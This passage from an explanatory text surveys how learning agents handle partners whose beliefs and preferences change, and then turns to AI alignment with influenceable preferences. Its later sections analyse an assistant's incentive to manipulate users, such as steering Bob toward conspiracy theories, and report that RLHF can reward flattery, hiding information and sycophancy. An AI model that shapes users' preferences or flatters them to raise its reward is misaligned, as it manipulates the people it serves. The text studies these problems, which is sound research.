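More sophisticated strategies can't completely remove this conflict. Suppose each player uses a strategy from an equilibrium built around its favourite concert. The player who prefers Bach can't average more than 2, because otherwise it would gain by leaving the Stravinsky equilibrium, and no player can gain by leaving an equilibrium. For the same reason, the other player can't average more than 1. If two strategies do better than this together, at least one of them doesn't belong to such an equilibrium, and a partner can exploit that strategy.

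The proposed agents also need a designer to list the standards in advance, and the tit-for-tat method requires each agent to know the other's payoffs. Stastny and colleagues point out that real parties may have reasons to misstate their preferences. Two agents could also share a standard but disagree because they hold different beliefs about the world, and a list of fairness standards does not resolve that kind of disagreement.

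## Partners whose goals, beliefs and preferences change

The same change in a partner's behavior can have different causes. Suppose Ben has lunch with a colleague every day. For months he suggested the noodle bar, but now he always suggests the salad bar. The table lists four possible explanations and evidence that would point to each.

| What changed | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Only his behaviour** | Ben still wants a quick lunch, but the noodle bar now has a queue | He goes back when the queue disappears |
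| **His beliefs** | He thinks, wrongly, that the noodle bar has closed | He goes back when he learns the truth |
| **His goal** | He has decided to eat more vegetables | He also orders vegetables elsewhere, whatever the queue |
| **His tastes, because of the lunches** | He first went to the salad bar to please his colleague and came to like it | Similar people who never had those lunches don't change in the same way |

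Ben's colleague may only need to notice the new pattern to predict where he will want to go tomorrow, but she can't choose a place he will like without knowing the cause.

A partner's choices alone may not reveal whether its beliefs or its values have changed, because choices depend on both. In the driving game, suppose a partner thinks the player will go left with probability q, and values meeting on the left at v and on the right at v′. The partner goes left if qv is greater than (1 − q)v′. If v and v′ are equal, the partner switches to the right when q falls from 0.6 to 0.4. It also switches if v′ doubles while q stays at 0.6. If the player then signals its intentions just clearly enough to bring q back to 0.6, only the partner whose belief changed returns to the left. A signal that raised q to 0.9 would bring both partners back, so it wouldn't show which change had occurred.

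Researchers need a comparison group to tell whether an interaction changed someone's tastes, because people change for many other reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition (deliberately deciding to want something else).

People's answers can also change even when their preferences don't. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's judgements. In the study, one rewording of the question people answered helped a program learn the intended goal more accurately, but another had no consistent benefit.

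Some preferences are fairly stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people reread what they had written roughly 22 months earlier about how an AI system should behave, and 92 per cent agreed that it still represented their preferences. This figure may overstate how stable their preferences were, because agreeing with an old answer is easier than writing a new one.

*HorizonBench* (2026) offers better data on what causes preferences to change. About 160 people rated the same 52 preferences in seven surveys and forecast their later ratings. They also rated preferences linked to events they were planning and reported whether the events took place, so researchers can compare changes with and without the event. But people whose plans fell through may differ in other ways from those whose plans went ahead. Also, 87 per cent of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training.

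### Five responses to change

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning methods by how they deal with a changing partner, and illustrate the categories with the repeated prisoner's dilemma:

- *Ignore the change.* The player treats the partner's strategy as fixed, as fictitious play does, even if the partner later switches to tit for tat.
- *Forget old data.* The player gives recent moves more weight, or adjusts its strategy faster when things go badly, as "Win or Learn Fast" does.
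- *Respond to known kinds of partner.* The player might know that the partner switches at random among tit for tat, win-stay, lose-shift and a bullying strategy. It estimates which one is in use, much as in Bayesian type inference, and plans for possible switches.
- *Learn models of the partner.* The player starts without a list and builds a model of each strategy it meets. If the partner returns to an old strategy, the player can use the old model again. These methods usually assume that changes are rare.
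- *Reason about the partner's reasoning.* The player considers what the partner expects it to do.

In rock-paper-scissors, the best move depends on how far the partner reasons. Suppose a simple player always throws rock. A partner who expects this throws paper, and a player who expects the paper throws scissors. If that player has overestimated the partner's reasoning and the partner is simple, scissors loses to rock. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If the player thinks the partner throws rock with probability s and paper otherwise, scissors scores 1 − 2s on average and paper scores s, so scissors is better only if s is below one third.

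The categories are ordered from least to most sophisticated, but the more sophisticated methods make more assumptions. Some methods also assume that the partner's strategy changes only slightly each round, while others allow sudden switches.

### How quickly to forget

In the driving game, suppose the partner goes left for 100 rounds and then always goes right. A player who responds to the partner's whole record keeps going left for about 100 more rounds, until the partner's right moves outnumber the left ones.

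If the player instead multiplies the weight of every past move by 0.9 each round, then after the partner has gone right for n rounds, the older moves hold almost exactly 0.9ⁿ of the total weight. Their share falls below half between round six (0.53) and round seven (0.48), so the player follows after seven rounds. The player would also need seven rounds if the partner had first gone left for 1,000, whereas a player who weights the whole record equally would need about 1,000.

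The drawback is that the forgetful player always works from a small sample. If a steady partner goes left at random 60 per cent of the time, these are the typical errors (standard errors) in the player's estimate of that figure:

| | Whole record | Past weighted by 0.9 a round |
|---|---|---|
| **After 100 rounds** | 4.9 points | 11.2 points |
| **After 1,000 rounds** | 1.5 points | 11.2 points |

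With a weight of 0.9, the estimate is never more accurate than an ordinary average of 19 moves. The estimate falls below 50 per cent in about 19 per cent of rounds, and the player then mistakenly goes right. This reduces the player's average payoff from 0.6 to about 0.56.

A weight of 0.99 reduces the long-run error to 3.5 points, but when the partner switches after 100 rounds, the player takes another 49 rounds to follow. A *sliding window*, which counts only the most recent moves, involves the same trade-off. With a window of 13 rounds, the player again follows after seven rounds. The best setting depends on how often the partner changes, which the player may not know.

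### Detecting a change

A player that steadily forgets old data loses useful information when its partner hasn't changed. It can instead keep the data until they no longer predict the partner's moves well. Suppose the player's model normally predicts 90 per cent of the moves correctly, and the player suspects a change after five errors within ten rounds. If the partner hasn't changed, the chance of five or more errors in a given ten rounds is only about 1 in 600. If the partner changes and the model's accuracy falls to 20 per cent, the player suspects a change after about six rounds.

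Reducing the limit to three errors cuts the delay to about four rounds. But three or more errors occur by chance in 7 per cent of sets of ten, so the player will often conclude that the partner has changed when it hasn't.

After detecting a change, the player can start learning again or reuse a stored response. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) presents a method that stores responses to a fixed set of partner strategies and tracks a running error in its predictions of the partner's actions. When the error indicates that the partner has switched strategies, the method chooses the response to whichever strategy now seems most likely. An earlier method, BPR+, looks for changes in the player's rewards instead of the partner's actions. According to the 2024 paper, this works poorly when play doesn't divide into separate episodes with regular rewards.

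Stored responses can fail if the partner is also working out what the player will do. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) compares Bayes-ToMoP, a method that allows for such partners, with a simpler method that reuses stored responses. Both quickly identified partners who switched among fixed strategies, but only Bayes-ToMoP kept up when the partner began to reason about the player's strategy. In these tests, the partner chose only from strategies the player already knew.

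Some changes in a partner's strategy don't show up in its moves. If both players always defect and the partner switches to tit for tat, the partner keeps defecting. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe R-MAX#, a method that can detect such changes by returning to situations it hasn't tried recently. Here, the player could cooperate once every 20 rounds. This lowers the player's average payoff by 0.05 a round if the partner still always defects, and it reveals a switch to tit for tat within about 20 rounds.

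### People who adapt to a robot

A player may also want to know whether its own actions would change the partner. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, studied a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The person wants the arm to pick up one bottle first, but the robot's program treats the other bottle as the better choice.

In one model of human-robot collaboration, whenever the robot heads for a different goal from the person's, the person switches to the robot's goal with probability α, called *adaptability*. A person with an α of 0 never switches, and one with an α of 1 switches immediately. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) applies the same idea to a person and a robot carrying a table, who may try to turn it in different directions. The model assumes that people respond only to the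 robot's last few actions.

If the robot and the person push a table in opposite directions, it doesn't move, so the robot has a reason to give way to a stubborn person. But the robot arm could ignore the joystick, so Nikolaidis and colleagues gave it a penalty of 0.32 for each step of disagreement, along with a reward of 11 for the better bottle and 10 for the other. One more step of disagreement adds a penalty of 0.32 and has a probability α of gaining 1. If we ignore discounting and the limited length of the movement, the robot should insist when α is above 0.32 and otherwise give way.

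The robot has to estimate α from the person's reactions. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes how the arm can start by moving straight ahead. If the person stops pushing the joystick to the left and follows, the robot raises its estimate of α.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested three versions of the robot with 51 people, who each did the task three times. Each participant first chose a bottle, and the researchers then made the other one the better choice. When the robot estimated the person's adaptability, 9 of 16 people steered towards the better bottle in the last trial. When the robot always followed the person's preference, only 2 of 17 changed bottles at any point. The third version always went for the better bottle and so earned the most, but people trusted it less than the version that estimated adaptability.

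Trust in the version of the robot that estimated adaptability was not significantly lower than trust in the one that always complied, but groups of 16 and 17 are too small to show that trust was equal. The bottles were also placed symmetrically, so people had little reason to care which came first. The experiment shows that a robot can change what people ask it to do, but not that their underlying preferences changed.

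### Preference shifts after talking to an assistant

Recent studies of AI assistants come closer to measuring changes in preferences. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI system or with another participant. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text chat. The AI system was ChatGPT in one experiment and Claude in another.

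Of the people who talked to an AI system, 70.1 per cent said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who talked to a person. The gap is strong evidence that the conversation affected later choices. At the start, about 68 per cent of the first group and 62 per cent of the second had wanted AI, so most of the gap came from people who became less interested in AI after talking to a person, rather than from AI drawing people away from human company.

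Part of the change also seems to have been in beliefs. After talking to an AI system, people thought it gave better emotional support than they had expected. Those who had first wanted a human now rated AI's support about as highly as those who had chosen AI rated it before the conversation. Such a change in belief can change someone's choice even if they still want the same things from a conversation.

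A longer trial with 981 people gives better evidence of a move towards AI. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal issues. They could choose both.

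| Topics | AI, before | AI, after | Human, before | Human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| **Own choice** | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| **Non-personal** | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The difference from the non-personal group remained after the researchers adjusted for initial preferences, except that the fall in choosing a human was not significant for people who picked their own topics. Participants said what they would do, but the researchers didn't track whom they actually turned to. Many of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out or were ineligible for the final analysis, which could have affected the groups differently.

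People were more likely to choose AI afterwards if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings or if they had often shared problems with it. But these behaviours were not randomly assigned, so someone who was already becoming more comfortable with AI might have shared more problems for that reason.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect in its title from a three-week study with 12 sessions. A sycophantic assistant flatters people or agrees with them too readily. In the first survey, participants described how they felt about chatbots in general, but in the weekly surveys they described how they felt about the particular chatbot they were using, so comparing the answers doesn't show how much each person's preference changed.

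### When the assistant can change the standard

An assistant whose payoff is its user's satisfaction can raise that payoff by serving the user better or by making the user easier to satisfy. Making the user easier to satisfy differs from opponent shaping because it changes how the partner judges the result rather than what the partner does. Yet according to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), most training methods and measures for language models assume fixed preferences, even though people's goals can shift over months of use.

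Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to include such changes. They add a variable θ for the person's *cognitive state*, meaning anything that affects how the person evaluates the assistant's actions. An action a in state s now changes both the situation and the person, with probabilities

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

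and the person evaluates the step by a reward function R_θ that depends on θ. Because θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, the model allows for all four explanations of Ben's lunches but doesn't tell them apart.

Carroll and colleagues say that an assistant influences a person if θ develops differently than it would have if the assistant had always done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best under that objective influences the person. Comparing an assistant with one that does nothing is hard in practice. In the 28-day trial, for example, everyone used ChatGPT, so the results show the effect of the topic but not the effect of having an assistant.

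The main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the assistant shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He values the first step at −100 and each later one at +100, so n steps have a total value of 100(n − 2). An assistant that adds up the values Bob assigns at the time of each step will always show him conspiracy theories if it plans more than two steps ahead.

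The further ahead the assistant plans, the smaller the benefit needed to justify influencing the person. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of problems in which the person can change only once and can't change back. If the person's evaluations would average even slightly higher after the change than the assistant could achieve without it, influencing the person is the best policy over a long enough period. For example, a change that loses 1,000 points once and gains 1 point per step makes up for that loss after 1,000 steps.

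They compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Real-time** | The person at each moment | Can reward making the person easier to please |
| **Final** | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| **Initial** | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| **Natural shifts** | The person as they would have become without the assistant | Can still reward influence, and rules out helping the person develop better preferences |
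| **Constrained real-time** | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |
| **Myopic** | The person now, ignoring later steps | Can still reward influence |
| **Privileged** | One version of the person, chosen in advance | Somebody has to choose the version |
| **ParetoUD** | Every version the person could become | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |

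The final objective is worst for Bob, because a single step can make him approve of that step. The initial objective protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant tries to keep him one, and would turn him back if he changed his mind.

An assistant that acts on someone's initial preferences can still have an incentive to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there, even though he now values each step at −10.

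Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either. A recommendation system that plans this way uses clickbait because it gets more attention now, even though it makes users trust later recommendations less. A system that plans further ahead may predict this loss of trust and avoid clickbait.

Existing systems roughly match some of these objectives, under simplifying assumptions. Recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the real-time objective. RLHF for chatbots resembles the final objective when people judge a response after reading it, which can reward the chatbot for flattering them or hiding information. A system that first learns someone's preferences and then optimises for them over a long period resembles the initial objective.

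ParetoUD allows a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among these, it chooses one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. The two versions of Bob disagree so strongly that only inaction qualifies.

Carroll and colleagues point out that one can't tell from the numbers which influence is acceptable. Suppose the assistant instead gives Bob piano lessons, which he hates at first and later loves. The numbers could be the same as before, but many people would now approve of the influence.

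### Whose preferences count, and when

Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food but later tells it to forget that and order fast food. *static vs dynamic alignment*, a paper posted on an online forum, distinguishes an AI system that follows what a person wanted during training from one that follows what the person wants now. It argues that the second is better, which would favour Alice's present wishes, but that training is more likely to produce the first.

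Following present wishes respects Alice's right to change her mind. But her first request was about how to treat the second, so following only the second prevents her from binding herself in advance. It also doesn't protect Bob once the assistant has changed what he wants. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a reward function can't directly express a preference about how one's own preferences should change, a limitation they acknowledge.

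Another approach is to ask why the preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) separates legitimate changes, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. People's later moral judgements deserve more weight if they reflect more thought, but the earlier ones may be the better guide if people have merely stopped considering all the information.

When a person's preferences change because of new information, an assistant can aim for what the person would want if better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that this doesn't help when values change through drift or a deliberate decision, because neither the earlier nor the later preferences are better informed. Ben's false belief about the noodle bar is therefore easier to deal with than his new liking for salad.

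*Constructive Alignment* (2026) rejects the goal of avoiding all influence, arguing that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself. For example, Shi and colleagues suggest that assistants encourage users to seek support from other people too, which would also be an attempt to influence those users. *Constructive Alignment* also argues that ParetoUD becomes trivial without some way to judge changes in preference.

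This is a fair objection to ParetoUD in cases like Bob's, but acting on it gives more power to whoever decides which changes are good. Carroll and colleagues accept that designers must either risk doing too little or make such judgements and risk harmful influence. They take some comfort that people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

The problem also arises for groups. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) notes that a society's preferences change, and that AI systems could affect them by changing individuals' views or the make-up of the population. A system that follows the majority and also affects people's opinions can help create the majority it later follows.
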